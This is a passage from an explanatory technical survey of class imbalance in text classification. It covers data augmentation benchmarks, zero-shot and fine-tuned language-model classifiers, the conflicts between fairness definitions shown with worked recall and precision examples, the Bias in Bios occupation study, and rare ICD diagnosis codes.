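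Annotators sometimes agree with one another but follow a rule that the label's name doesn't express. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) describes a hate-speech dataset whose annotators also applied the label "Incitement to Violence" to posts promoting hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group. The annotators gave the label to 150 test posts, but a model that applied the name literally gave it to only 85.

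### Long lists of labels

Text datasets labelled by news topic, patent class or clinical code often have long-tailed labels, with a few common ones and many rare ones. *Automated ICD Classification of Psychiatric Diagnoses* (2026) found no predictive success for four diagnosis codes, which had 1, 2, 10 and 55 samples.

A long list of labels creates imbalance even if every label is equally common. Programs often train a separate yes-or-no classifier for each label, so with 100 equally common labels, each classifier has one positive example for every 99 negative ones. When some labels are rarer than others, the rarest also have few examples in total. Labels overlap more too, because dividing a subject more finely produces more labels that differ only slightly.

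### Copied and generated examples

If a class has too few texts, an obvious remedy is to make more, which researchers call text augmentation. *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity* (Inoshita, 2026) compares 11 augmentation methods, plus training without augmentation, on seven English datasets. For each dataset, Inoshita took 5,000 training texts, added about as many artificial ones, and trained DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, on them. Each combination of method and dataset was run five times with different random seeds.

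Seven of the eleven methods generate new text with Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The other four don't use a large language model to generate text. One replaces, inserts, swaps and deletes words, another inserts random punctuation, and a third translates each text into German and back. The fourth, EmbSMOTE, adapts SMOTE to text. It turns texts into lists of numbers, picks a point between two texts of the same class, and returns the training text of that class nearest to the point, so in practice it duplicates existing texts.

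On the three nearly balanced datasets, the choice of method changed macro-F1 by at most 0.011. The table gives macro-F1 and imbalance ratios for the other four.

| Method | Emo, 6 classes (9.5) | TREC, 6 classes (15.9) | GoEmotions, 13 classes (15.6) | GoEmotions, 28 classes (528) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 0.801 | 0.903 | 0.460 | 0.182 |
| Word edits (EDA) | 0.861 | 0.955 | 0.590 | 0.277 |
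| Random punctuation (AEDA) | 0.869 | 0.954 | 0.596 | 0.284 |
| Translation and back | 0.850 | 0.961 | 0.595 | 0.277 |
| EmbSMOTE | 0.860 | 0.958 | 0.597 | 0.292 |
| Paraphrase | 0.823 | 0.948 | 0.557 | 0.237 |
| Generation from the label (LCG) | 0.832 | 0.931 | 0.522 | 0.232 |
| AugGPT | 0.827 | 0.934 | 0.540 | 0.257 |
| CoTAM | 0.820 | 0.943 | 0.560 | 0.234 |
| LLM2LLM | 0.815 | 0.935 | 0.524 | 0.203 |
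| CIEGAD | 0.821 | 0.955 | 0.521 | 0.229 |
| VoidGen | 0.836 | 0.964 | 0.557 | 0.216 (one run) |

The 28-emotion dataset is the hardest case. Its largest class has about 1,580 training texts and its smallest has three. Augmentation raised macro-F1 from 0.18 to 0.29 at best, and results varied widely between classes. Six classes (embarrassment, grief, nervousness, pride, realization and relief) had an F1 of zero in every run of LCG and of the four methods that don't use a large language model, so the other 22 classes averaged about 0.37 with EmbSMOTE. Classes with at least 250 training texts scored between 0.62 and 0.90 with every method, and the methods differed mainly on classes with 20 to 250.

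Copying can't help a class that has almost no examples. Three texts about grief contain the same few expressions however many times they appear in the training set, and adding a comma or translating them into German and back hardly changes that. Duplicates give those texts more weight in training, but the classifier still doesn't learn how other people would write about grief.

A language model can produce new expressions, but they may be the wrong ones. Texts generated from a label were about two to four times as long as the real ones, and on the emotion datasets they clustered in one or two places away from the real data. Inoshita argues that some generated texts also don't belong to the intended class and are therefore mislabeled. A model may generate plausible expressions of grief that don't match how these particular writers express it or where the annotators drew the line between grief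 and sadness. CIEGAD and VoidGen, which generate texts for thinly covered parts of a class, occasionally raised the F1 scores of some of the six classes above zero, to between 0.07 and 0.33. Per-class results for two other generation methods, paraphrasing and AugGPT, were not available.

Much of the gain from augmentation may come from longer training rather than from the new texts. Every run made three passes through its training data, so doubling the texts also doubled the training steps, from about 470 to about 940. The extra steps could help because networks learn rare classes slowly. Adding random punctuation, which gives no information about emotions, did almost as well as the best method. The benchmark did not include a run with six passes through the original texts, which would have tested this explanation.

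The generators were also small. When Inoshita replaced Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B, a newer model of the same size, CIEGAD's score on the 28 emotions rose from 0.229 to 0.281, which is statistically indistinguishable from EmbSMOTE's 0.292. Inoshita concludes that the weakness lies in generating text first and checking it afterwards, not in the language model. That conclusion looks too strong, because changing the model removed about four-fifths of the gap on the most imbalanced dataset. Inoshita acknowledges that much larger models might change the result, and that the study used only one classifier and one amount of added text.

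CIEGAD also scored slightly higher than EmbSMOTE on the 13-emotion dataset when there were only 500 or 1,000 training texts. At 1,000, its macro-F1 was 0.200, compared with 0.184 for EmbSMOTE. These differences are smaller than the variation between runs, so they are weak evidence that generation is better when data are scarce.

Avela and Ilmonen take the missing words from the majority class instead. Their program generates artificial minority texts one word at a time, choosing each word from those that follow the previous one in real texts of either class. On the rarest categories of full Reuters articles, balanced accuracy was 0.66 with no added texts, 0.71 with duplicates and 0.82 with their method. F1 was 0.38, 0.49 and 0.44, respectively, so the classifier found more members of the rare categories with their method than with duplicates but also raised more false alarms.

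### Classifying from an instruction alone

In zero-shot classification, a large language model classifies a message from a written instruction, without labelled examples. This avoids the shortage of training examples, since the model has already been trained on many texts about fires that contain words like "melted" and "scorched". But the instruction rarely specifies how common the class is or exactly what the annotators counted as part of it.

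*Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (Proboszcz and Cichosz, 2026) tested Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 3.1 on screening medical articles for 15 reviews of drugs. Experts had already decided from each abstract whether to keep the article, and had kept between 2% and 35% of the articles in each review. The models answered yes or no for each abstract. With the simpler of the two best prompts, recall averaged 93%, but precision averaged only 23%. The experts kept 19% of the articles in the average review, so keeping every article would have given a precision of 19% on average.

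These models flagged nearly everything, whereas most trained classifiers err by missing the rare class. One likely reason is that the experts had rejected articles for specific faults, such as the wrong study design or the wrong patients, but the models were prompted only to judge whether an article was high-quality and on the topic.

Proboszcz and Cichosz found that the probability a model gave to "yes" ranked the articles better than the model's answer did. The average area under the precision-recall curve was 0.36 with the probabilities and 0.23 with the answers. A service that can obtain these probabilities can choose its own cut-off.

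A trained classifier gets its prior from the class frequencies in its training data. A zero-shot model has only an implicit prior, the term Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) use in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* for the average probability a model gives each class over many texts. They studied typed decision models, which were new in 2026 and which take a text and a list of options and return a probability for each option. They tested Jev, Tev1-4B and Nimble-9B, and the general models underlying the last two. On a dataset of customer requests, the implicit priors were within 3.3 percentage points of the true class frequencies, measured as the share of probability that would have to move between classes to make the two match. The distance was 17 to 38 points on financial sentiment and 23 to 27 on hate speech.

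Zero-shot models do worst on classes defined only by how annotators used the label. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku and DeepSeek V3 on reports of attacks. On bombings, the most common type, Gemini had an F1 of 0.95, and a model trained on labelled reports had 0.96. On the class "Unknown", the three zero-shot models scored 0.07, 0.03 and 0.09, while two trained models scored 0.65 and 0.61. A model can't infer from the word "unknown" when a human coder gave up on identifying the type of attack, and this explains the low scores more than rarity does.

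### Examples in the prompt

Adding a few labelled examples to the prompt can show a model what the annotators meant, but it also distorts the model's estimate of how common each class is. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) lists three biases that earlier researchers identified: models favour labels that are frequent among the examples, the labels of the last examples in the prompt, and labels made of words that were common in their pretraining text.

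*BiasICL* (2025) measured the first of these biases. When the researchers raised the share of examples with a positive label, keeping the total number constant, the models' positive answers rose almost in proportion. The tests used chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions, so the size of the effect may differ for text.

Because of this bias, there is no obviously right way to choose prompt examples when a class is rare. If the support service picks 20 messages at random, there is an 82% chance that none of them is urgent. If it picks ten urgent and ten routine messages, the prompt makes urgent messages look as common as routine ones.

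Proboszcz and Cichosz compared several ways of choosing three examples. Random examples gave an average area under the precision-recall curve of 0.36, no better than having no examples. The three most similar articles gave 0.47, but choosing similar articles with exactly one positive and two negatives gave only 0.38. This is likely because the labels of the most similar articles are themselves informative, and a fixed mix removes that information. If all three were rejected, for example, the new article probably should be too.

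Even with the best examples, the language models scored no higher on average than the older methods. Llama 3.1 8B scored highest among them, at 0.495, while GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.439 and GPT-4.1 mini 0.335. Naive Bayes scored 0.499 and a tuned random forest 0.556, though both were trained on all the labelled articles. The language models are all small or medium-sized and date from 2025 or earlier.

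### Training a large model on the task

Fine-tuning continues a language model's training on labelled examples of the task, so it adds the annotators' decisions to the model's broad knowledge of language. In *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts*, Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins (2025) fine-tuned Gemma, Mistral and Llama-2, each with about 7 billion parameters, to recognise threats. They mixed 915 threatening texts first with 1,000 harmless ones and then with 5,000.

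In the larger mixture, Mistral had an F1 of 84% and Llama-2 81%, compared with 59% for BERT and 56% for a method based on word counts. Model size alone doesn't explain the result, because Gemma scored only 57%. Imbalance still lowered the scores, since Mistral had scored 92% and BERT 78% with only 1,000 harmless texts from the same source. Some of that drop comes just from lower prevalence reducing precision.

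The task was easier than real threat detection. The harmless texts all came from material that raters had judged not hateful, so the models never had to distinguish threats from insults, which is the difficult part. About a third of the threats came from a collection that supplied no harmless texts, so a model could partly succeed by recognising the source. The imbalance ratio was only 5.5, and 915 examples are plenty for a rare class. With fewer examples, fine-tuning can still produce a model that never flags anything, as happened in the Lebanese helpline study.

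### The newest models

In November 2026, Šuppa and Kopčan tested how many specialised text classifiers a current model, Jev, can replace without training. They substituted Jev for each paper's own method on 46 English test sets from 24 recent papers. Jev matched or beat the paper's method on 12 of them. It succeeded on five of the six test sets with two labels and on none of the five with more than 300. On a medical set with 1,154 labels, its macro-F1 was 33, compared with 54 for the paper's method. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions, Cloudflare's Clef and Microsoft-Decision-1 had much the same pattern of successes and failures.

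The researchers chose one main cause for each of the 34 test sets on which Jev fell short. In 18 cases it was an annotation rule that the label's name didn't express, and in four it was the size of the label set. To test the first explanation, they added sentences that stated the rules, which raised scores by 2.5 points on average. Fully rewritten sets of questions, tuned on labelled examples, raised them by 14.4. So unstated rules do cause errors, but either they explain only part of the shortfall or a sentence is often not enough to convey them.

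With 500 training examples and some more for validation, tuned questions closed a median of 72% of the gap between Jev and the papers' methods. Fine-tuning smaller BERT-type models closed 59%, and fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, closed 97%. Iqbal and colleagues found that the number of labels needed to overtake Jev varies greatly with the task. A BERT-type classifier needed 100 to 250 labels on hate speech but at least 2,500 on one set of user requests, and on another set it never clearly overtook Jev.

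Neither study broke down its results by how rare each class was, so they don't show how well the newest models find a class that makes up 1% of cases. They suggest that the support service should try a current model with a clear definition of "urgent" before collecting thousands of labels. If it then fine-tunes the model on 500 randomly chosen messages, only about five of them would be urgent. It could first use the model to pick out likely urgent messages for staff to label, but those would tend to be the ones the model already recognises.

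## How a rare class becomes a group's disadvantage

When a classifier misses an urgent message, the customer who wrote it waits longer for help. Class imbalance can make such misses affect some people more than others, and it can do so in three ways.

The rare class may be a group of people. If one patient in 10,000 has a certain disease, the classifier's recall on that class is the share of those patients it detects, and everyone it misses has the disease. Comparing groups within the class can fail to show the problem. A classifier that never flags anyone has a recall of zero for both men and women, so its recall gap, the difference in recall between two groups for the same class, is also zero. The disadvantage shows only when these patients are compared with people who have a more common disease.

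The class may also be rarer in one group than in another. Suppose 10% of messages from business customers are urgent, but only 1% of messages from households are. A classifier that can tell businesses from households will need stronger evidence to label a household's message urgent than a business's.

Finally, a group may be small in the training data even though the class is as common in that group as in others. The support service has only one urgent message from its Welsh writers, so the classifier classifies their messages using what it has learned from everyone else's.

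### Four meanings of equal treatment

Researchers have proposed many definitions of fairness between groups. Four of them compare rates calculated from each group's confusion matrix. In the table, Y = 1 means a person belongs to the class, F = 1 means the classifier flags the person, and G is the person's group.

| Name | What must be the same in both groups | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The share of people flagged | P(F = 1 given G) |
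| Equal opportunity | Recall | P(F = 1 given Y = 1 and G) |
| Equalised odds | Recall and the false positive rate | P(F = 1 given Y and G), for Y = 1 and Y = 0 |
| Equal precision | Precision | P(Y = 1 given F = 1 and G) |

Demographic parity is also called statistical parity, and equal precision is also called predictive parity. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equal opportunity and equalised odds. One of its arguments for equalised odds is that a perfect classifier always satisfies it. A perfect classifier can violate demographic parity. If 10% of one group and 1% of another belong to the class, it flags 10% and 1%, and parity would require mistakes.

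### The same score in two groups

Suppose groups A and B each have 10,000 people and differ only in prevalence, which is 10% in A and 1% in B. The score from the two-curve example works equally well in both groups, averaging +1 for members of the class and −1 for everyone else.

The most accurate cut-off is 1.10 for A and 2.30 for B. With these cut-offs, the classifier finds 46% of the class members in A and 10% of those in B, a recall gap of 36 percentage points. Class members in B score just as high as those in A, but because the class is rarer in B, a given score is weaker evidence of membership there. At a score of 1.10, a person in A has a 50% chance of belonging to the class and a person in B has an 8% chance.

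This can happen even with a single cut-off. If a word appeared in every message from B and in none from A, logistic regression trained on plenty of data would give the word a weight of −2.4, the logarithm of the ratio of B's prior odds to A's. That weight has the same effect as a higher cut-off for B.

The next table keeps the cut-off for A at 1.10 and shows what each definition of fairness would require in B.

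| Group and rule | Cut-off | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.10 | 46% | 1.8% | 74% | 6.2% |
| B, highest accuracy | 2.30 | 10% | 0.05% | 67% | 0.15% |
| B, equalised odds | 1.10 | 46% | 1.8% | 21% | 2.2% |
| B, equal precision | 2.49 | 7% | 0.02% | 74% | 0.09% |
| B, demographic parity | 0.59 | 66% | 5.6% | 11% | 6.2% |

Applying A's cut-off to both groups equalizes recall and the false positive rate, but a flag is then right 74% of the time in A and only 21% in B. In B, the number of people missed falls from 90 to 54 while false alarms rise from 5 to 178, which is nearly five more false alarms for each extra person found. Equalizing precision makes a flag equally trustworthy in both groups but lowers B's recall below its original level. Demographic parity makes recall higher in B than in A, reversing the original gap, but nearly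 nine in ten flags in B are wrong.

The gap in recall between groups A and B remains even when the cut-offs account for how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is nine times as bad, the best cut-offs give recalls of 84% in A and 42% in B, as found earlier for these two prevalences.

Which group is worse off depends on what a flag leads to. With the most accurate cut-offs, class members in B are missed far more often than those in A, which harms them if a flag brings treatment. But non-members in A are about 37 times as likely to be flagged as non-members in B, which harms them if a flag brings a fraud investigation.

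### Why the definitions conflict

No row for B in the table matches A in every column, and a cleverer choice of cut-off wouldn't help. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the reason from the confusion matrix. In a group of n people with prevalence p, the classifier finds n × p × recall members of the class and raises n × (1 − p) × FPR false alarms, where FPR is the false positive rate. The ratio of false alarms to finds is also (1 − precision)/precision. Setting the two expressions for this ratio equal and rearranging gives:

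FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − precision)/precision] × recall

If two groups have the same precision and recall, the last two factors are the same for both. The first factor is the prior odds, so if prevalence differs, the false positive rates must differ too, unless the classifier produces no false positives or detects no positive cases. In the example, equal precision and recall would make the false positive rate in A 11 times the rate in B.

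Chouldechova was responding to a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. The company that makes COMPAS replied that its high-risk ratings had equal precision for both groups, and both claims were true. In the data, which came from one Florida county, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a score with equal precision for both groups had to have unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates, or both.

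The conflict can arise with common classes such as reoffending, but rarity makes it easier for groups to differ a lot in relative terms. Reoffending rates of 51% and 39% are 12 percentage points apart, and the prior odds differ by a factor of 1.6. If a disease affects 2% of one group and 1% of another, the rates are only one percentage point apart, but the prior odds differ by a factor of about two.

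Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for probabilities, before anyone chooses a cut-off. They started from three conditions:

- The probabilities are calibrated within each group, so that among people given a probability of 20%, one in five belongs to the class.
- Members of the class have the same average probability in both groups.
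- Non-members have the same average probability in both groups.

The proof takes a few lines. Calibration implies that the probabilities in a group add up to the number of class members in it. Let y be the average probability for members and x the average for non-members. Dividing the total by the size of the group gives

p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, and so x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y)

The last two conditions make x and y the same in both groups. If p differs between the groups, the equation can hold in both only if y = 1 and x = 0, which means the classifier predicts perfectly. All three conditions can therefore hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same prevalence. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the conditions can hold approximately only if one of these exceptions holds approximately. The result applies however the probabilities are produced, including by human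 judgement.

In the two-group example, a classifier with exact probabilities gives members of the class an average probability of 47% in A and 16% in B. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) measures the two kinds of failure. Miscalibration is how much a person's group still helps predict the outcome once we know the score, and imbalance is how much the group still helps predict the score once we know the outcome.

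Demographic parity also conflicts with equalised odds. The share of a group that the classifier flags is p × recall + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is the prevalence of the class in that group and FPR is the false positive rate. If two groups have the same recall and FPR but different prevalence, their shares can match only if recall equals FPR. The classifier then flags members and non-members of the class equally often, which is no better than guessing. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by plotting the two conditions.

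Equal recall is still possible under these results, but when prevalence differs between groups, it requires trade-offs in the other measures. Someone has to choose which measures matter most for the decision at hand.

### When one rule serves both groups

In the worked example, a single cut-off on the score removed the recall gap because class members had the same distribution of scores in both groups. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (Ma, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) examines what happens when class members differ between the groups but the classifier applies the same rule to everyone, without using group membership. The paper proves two theorems, one for differing prevalence and one for unequal group size.

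Both theorems compare two classifiers. The first knows the exact probabilities for the mixed population and flags anyone whose probability of belonging to the class is at least 0.5. The second is for a population in which one kind of imbalance has been removed. Both proofs have the same three steps. First, removing the imbalance raises the log-odds of people just below the cut-off, so the rule flags more of them. Second, the additional class members it flags come disproportionately from group B. Third, enough class members are just below the cut-off for this increase to matter.

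For differing prevalence, suppose the class is more common in A than in B. The researchers imagine adding class members from B until the prevalences match. This raises the log-odds of a person with features x by

log(1 + (R − 1) × s(x))

where R is the ratio of A's prior odds to B's, and s(x) is B's share of the class members who have those features. The rise is largest for features that are found mainly among B's members. The theorem then states that

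recall gap ≥ [κ × c/(s_A × s_B)] × log(1 + (R − 1)(s_B + κ))

s_A and s_B are the two groups' shares of all class members. The constant κ measures how much larger B's share is just below the cut-off than overall, and c is the minimum density of class members just below the cut-off. If κ and c are both positive, the right-hand side is positive, so there must be a gap, and its guaranteed minimum size increases with R.

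The condition on κ is hard to meet, because B's members must be over-represented at every point in a band of width log R below the cut-off. In the worked example, B's share is the same at every score, so κ is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing. With groups of equal size, a rule that ignores the group would find 34% of class members in each. B's low prevalence would still harm both groups equally, since raising it to 10% would lift recall to 46% in each.

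Suppose that class members' scores average +1 in A but only +0.5 in B, perhaps because people in B describe the same emergency more mildly. With a shared cut-off of 2.30, recall is 10% in A and 4% in B, a gap of 6 points. A gap can be this small because the classifier misses nearly everyone in both groups, as it does here. Lowering the cut-off to 0.75 widens the gap to 20 points, and lowering it to 0 narrows it to 15. Below 0.75, a larger share of members score near the cut-off in B than in A, so lowering it further raises recall more in B. Above 0.75 the reverse is true, and the theorem's condition fails.

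The theorem on group size assumes that A makes up a share α of the population, with α above one half, and leaves the data within each group unchanged. As B's share grows, the log-odds at x rise wherever a person from B with features x is more likely to belong to the class than a person from A with the same features. If d is the slowest rate of this rise just below the cut-off, then

recall gap ≥ [κ × c × d/(s_A × s_B)] × (α − ½)

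The theorem requires d to be above zero. Suppose customers in both groups sometimes write "a small problem with the charger". In A, 30% of messages with that phrase are urgent, while in B, where people tend to understate, 80% are. If A sends 90% of the messages with the phrase, only 35% of them are urgent overall, so the classifier doesn't flag them and misses all of B's urgent messages that use it. If the groups sent equal numbers, 55% would be urgent and the classifier would flag them. The classifier makes no statistical error in either case, because it learns what the phrase usually means across both groups, and when A sends most of the messages, that depends mostly on how A uses the phrase.

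This differs from having too few examples, because the theorems assume unlimited data. Versions for real training sets subtract a term for estimation error and the limits of the model, and more data reduces only the estimation error. The effects the two theorems describe can also oppose each other. If the class is rarer in B, a person from B is usually less likely to belong to it than a person from A with the same features, so d is positive only where B's features are distinctive enough to outweigh the lower prevalence.

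κ, c and d are hard to measure in a real dataset, so the theorems identify causes of a recall gap but don't predict its size. Ma, Zhang and Zhang checked the theorems with two simulations that used logistic regression and 15 features. In the first, each group had 3,000 training cases. Half of A's cases belonged to the class, while the number of class members in B was reduced from 1,500 to 30. The recall gap grew at first, then shrank when the imbalance became extreme, because recall was getting worse in both groups. In the second, half of each group belonged to the class, and B shrank from 3,000 cases to 60 while A grew to keep the total at 6,000. The gap generally widened, but overall performance changed little, so the overall figures alone would not have revealed the problem.

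Small groups also suffer when the classifier has less evidence about them. Suppose the rare class makes up 10% of each of two groups, but the average scores of members and non-members of the class are one standard deviation apart in the first group and two in the second. With exact probabilities and the most accurate cut-off, recall is 4% in the first group and 46% in the second. Weak evidence rarely outweighs low prior odds, so few people in the first group get a high probability. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) found that, in practice, groups that were harder to predict tended to receive less extreme risk estimates. A programme that selected the people with the highest estimated risk would therefore probably take too few people from those groups.

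### Surgeons, nurses and 397,340 biographies

The best-known evidence of these effects in text comes from *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019). It concerns software that helps recruiters find candidates online, which has to infer people's occupations from their web pages. The researchers collected 397,340 English biographies from a public web archive, each opening with a sentence such as "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse". They removed that sentence and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest. The 28 occupations ranged in size from professor, with 118,400 biographies, to rapper, with 1,406, giving an imbalance ratio of 84. They used pronouns to identify whether each biography described a man or a woman.

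The researchers tried three kinds of classifier. One recorded which words occurred in the biography, another averaged ready-made numerical representations of the words, and the last was a neural network that processed the words in order. For each occupation, they subtracted the classifier's recall for men from its recall for women. This difference had a correlation of between 0.82 and 0.86 with the percentage of women in the occupation. In general, the smaller the share of women in an occupation, the worse the classifiers were at recognising the women in it, and the same was true for men.

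Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. The word-based classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones.

This is mainly a case of a class being rarer in one group, since women weren't a small group overall. In a random sample of 30,000 test biographies used in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026), 46.1% were of women. If that share holds for the whole test set, a woman was about a fifth as likely as a man to be a surgeon. A classifier that used "she" only as a clue to how common surgeons are among women would lower the log-odds of "surgeon" by about 1.6 whenever the word appeared.

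To see how much the classifiers relied on such words, De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names, swapped gendered words such as "he" and "she", and changed nothing else. Between 4.6% and 12.2% of the predictions changed, depending on the classifier. Some of the women whom a classifier had labelled professors or physicians were then correctly labelled surgeons.

The researchers then deleted names, pronouns and titles from the training and test data. Accuracy stayed about the same and the recall gaps shrank, but their correlation with the percentage of women was still between 0.71 and 0.74. A separate classifier could still guess gender correctly from the remaining words for up to 68% of the stripped biographies, in a sample balanced so that occupation gave no clue. The neural network also gave more weight to the word "women" once the pronouns were gone.

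The correlation doesn't prove that low prevalence caused the gaps. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that men and women in the same occupation may describe themselves differently or specialise in different things. If the vocabulary typical of a profession comes mostly from men, women's biographies will score lower even under a rule that ignores gender. This is the situation in the theorem on differing prevalence, where members of the class differ between the two groups.

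### How a small share gets smaller

A recall gap also changes who is represented among the people a classifier finds. If π is the share of women in an occupation, the ratio of women to men among those correctly identified is

[π/(1 − π)] × [women's recall/men's recall]

If women are the minority in an occupation and the classifier has lower recall for them than for men, women make up an even smaller share of the people it correctly identifies than of the occupation. De-Arteaga and colleagues call this compounding the imbalance. For example, women are 14.6% of the surgeons but 11.6% of the surgeons the classifier correctly identifies.

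The loss grows if the people found in one round become the candidates for the next. With recall fixed at the surgeons' figures, women's share would fall to 4.4% after five rounds. The researchers simulated ten rounds in which the recall gap depended on women's current share, and the under-represented gender's share shrank over time. Unlike the single-round result, the simulation assumes that people enter the pool only through the classifier, which is unlikely in a real labour market.

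### What later models do with the biographies

Later language models show much the same pattern. In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) trained a classifier based on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and found a correlation of 0.78 between an occupation's recall gap and its percentage of women.

*Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) tested how well Llama 3.1, a general-purpose model, identified people's occupations in a smaller version of the dataset. The model was right about 76% of the women and 69% of the men, and the overall recall gap was about 6 points. But the root mean square of the gaps in individual occupations was 28.5 points. Gaps that favour women in some occupations and men in others largely cancel in the overall figure. Part of the 28.5 could be noise, because the smaller dataset has few people in some combinations of gender and occupation. Four methods for reducing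 bias left the root mean square between 25.9 and 30.4 points.

A model can show the pattern without any training on the labelled biographies. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) tested a language model by giving it biographies with various first names and asking for the occupation. Recall was higher when the name's perceived gender matched the job's gender stereotype. The model was not trained on the dataset's class frequencies, so the association probably came from its pretraining text.

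*Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* tested 16 open models with at most 9 billion parameters and compared the occupations predicted for men with those predicted for women, without regard to the right answers. This is a form of demographic parity, and it can make a bad classifier look fairer than a more accurate one. SmolLM2-1.7B had a gap of 13.3% but labelled only 28.7% of the biographies correctly, while Qwen2.5-0.5B had a gap of 28.3% and labelled 47.1% correctly. A perfect classifier would also show a gap, because the men and women in the data have different occupations.

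These are all small or older models, so they are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

### When the fairness measure is the problem

A rare class makes fairness harder to measure as well as to achieve. In *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance* (2023), Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues examined six fairness measures, including differences between groups in accuracy, recall, precision and the share of people flagged. They calculated each measure for every possible pair of confusion matrices for two groups with 56 people in total, more than 553 million pairs, instead of testing particular classifiers.

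When the class had few members, the recall gap could take very few values, so a gap of exactly zero became much more likely by chance. If one group had no class members, its recall could not be calculated. Differences in precision were the least stable, partly because they depend on how many people the classifier flags. Differences in accuracy and in the share of people flagged were the most stable, and the researchers consider them the most reliable for imbalanced data.

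That advice is risky because accuracy can be stable when a class is rare simply because the class hardly affects it. With the most accurate cut-offs in the worked example, accuracy is 93% in A and 99% in B. Comparing accuracy would therefore suggest that the classifier works better for B, even though it misses nine in ten members of the class there. The share flagged also doesn't measure whether the flags are right.

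The researchers then trained six kinds of classifier to predict which people in a set of US census records had high incomes, and compared the results for women and men. Each training set and its test set together had 1,100 people. When only 1% had high incomes, a test set contained about four high earners, roughly two of each sex. With two high earners of each sex, the gap in recall can only be 0, 50 or 100 percentage points. At that prevalence, several of the classifiers also performed close to chance (the random forest had a ROC area of 0.51), so a gap near zero would be weak evidence of fairness. Brzezinski and colleagues acknowledge that treating every confusion matrix as equally likely is a strong assumption, and that using only 56 people exaggerates how often a measure shows perfect fairness or is undefined.

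A fairness score can also be misleading when a group is small. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) describes a simulation in which the predictions for a minority group were deliberately made worse. When the group was very small, a fairness score based on ranking was still comparatively high.

The mix of men and women in the test set can also affect the measured gaps. Orgad and Belinkov retested their classifier, unchanged, on biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. The correlation between the recall gap and the percentage of women barely changed, from 0.78 to 0.75. For the precision gap, the correlation went from 0.71 to −0.80 or −0.89, depending on how they balanced the data. In the original test set, nearly all the nurses are women, so a woman labelled a nurse usually is one. Balancing the data removes that advantage, and the negative correlation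 probably reflects the classifier's tendency to label women as nurses too readily.

Recall doesn't depend on prevalence in this way, so the recall gap is the better guide to who is being missed. But measuring it requires enough members of the rare class in both groups. When recall is about 60%, the support service would need roughly 184 urgent messages from each group to measure the gap to within ten percentage points. If 1% of messages are urgent, that means labeling about 18,400 messages from each group, but the service's Welsh customers have sent only 100.

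## Rare disease and fraud: who bears the errors

Detecting rare diseases and detecting fraud pose the same statistical problem, but the errors harm different people. In diagnosis, missing a case usually harms the patient more than a false alarm does. In fraud detection, a missed case costs a victim, a bank or taxpayers money, while a false alarm puts an innocent person under suspicion and may stop that person's payments. A benefits office therefore needs to know whom its classifier wrongly flags as well as whom it misses, whereas a hospital mostly needs to know about the misses.

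### Seventy thousand diagnosis codes

Much of the research on rare diagnoses in text concerns clinical coding. After a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a summary of the stay, and a trained coder translates it into codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). Hospitals use the codes for billing, and health agencies use them to count how common diseases are. The US version has more than 70,000 diagnosis codes. Motzfeldt, Edin and colleagues (2025) report in *Code Like Humans* that a coder spends about half an hour on an average inpatient case and has to find the most specific code that fits. Sepsis appears 39 times in the classification, including separate codes for sepsis from anthrax and sepsis after a medical procedure.

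Automatic medical coding is text classification with several labels per text. Most codes have very few training examples. In MIMIC-IV, a large public collection of US hospital records, over 70% of the 26,096 codes occur fewer than 10 times, according to *Enhancing Rare Codes via Probability-Biased Directed Graph Attention for Long-Tail ICD Coding* (2025). Rare codes are also easy to confuse with codes of similar meaning, as Cheng, Liesaputra and Trotman (2026) point out in *CoLa-ICD*.

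Classifiers do even worse on codes that never occur in the training data. A standard trained classifier has no useful weights for these codes, so developers leave them off the list of possible answers. Motzfeldt and colleagues report that most earlier systems covered only the codes found in the MIMIC records, about a tenth of the full list. If a patient's disease has one of the other codes, the classifier will miss it whatever the summary contains.

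### How an average hides missing codes

Suppose a hospital uses 1,000 codes, and the 100 most common make up 95% of the codes it assigns. A program finds 70% of the uses of each common code, with a precision of 70%, and never assigns the other 900. Its micro-F1, which pools all the decisions, is 0.68. If it did as well on the rare codes, its micro-F1 would be 0.70, so ignoring 90% of the codes lowers the score by only 0.02. Ignoring them lowers its macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each code, from 0.70 to 0.07.

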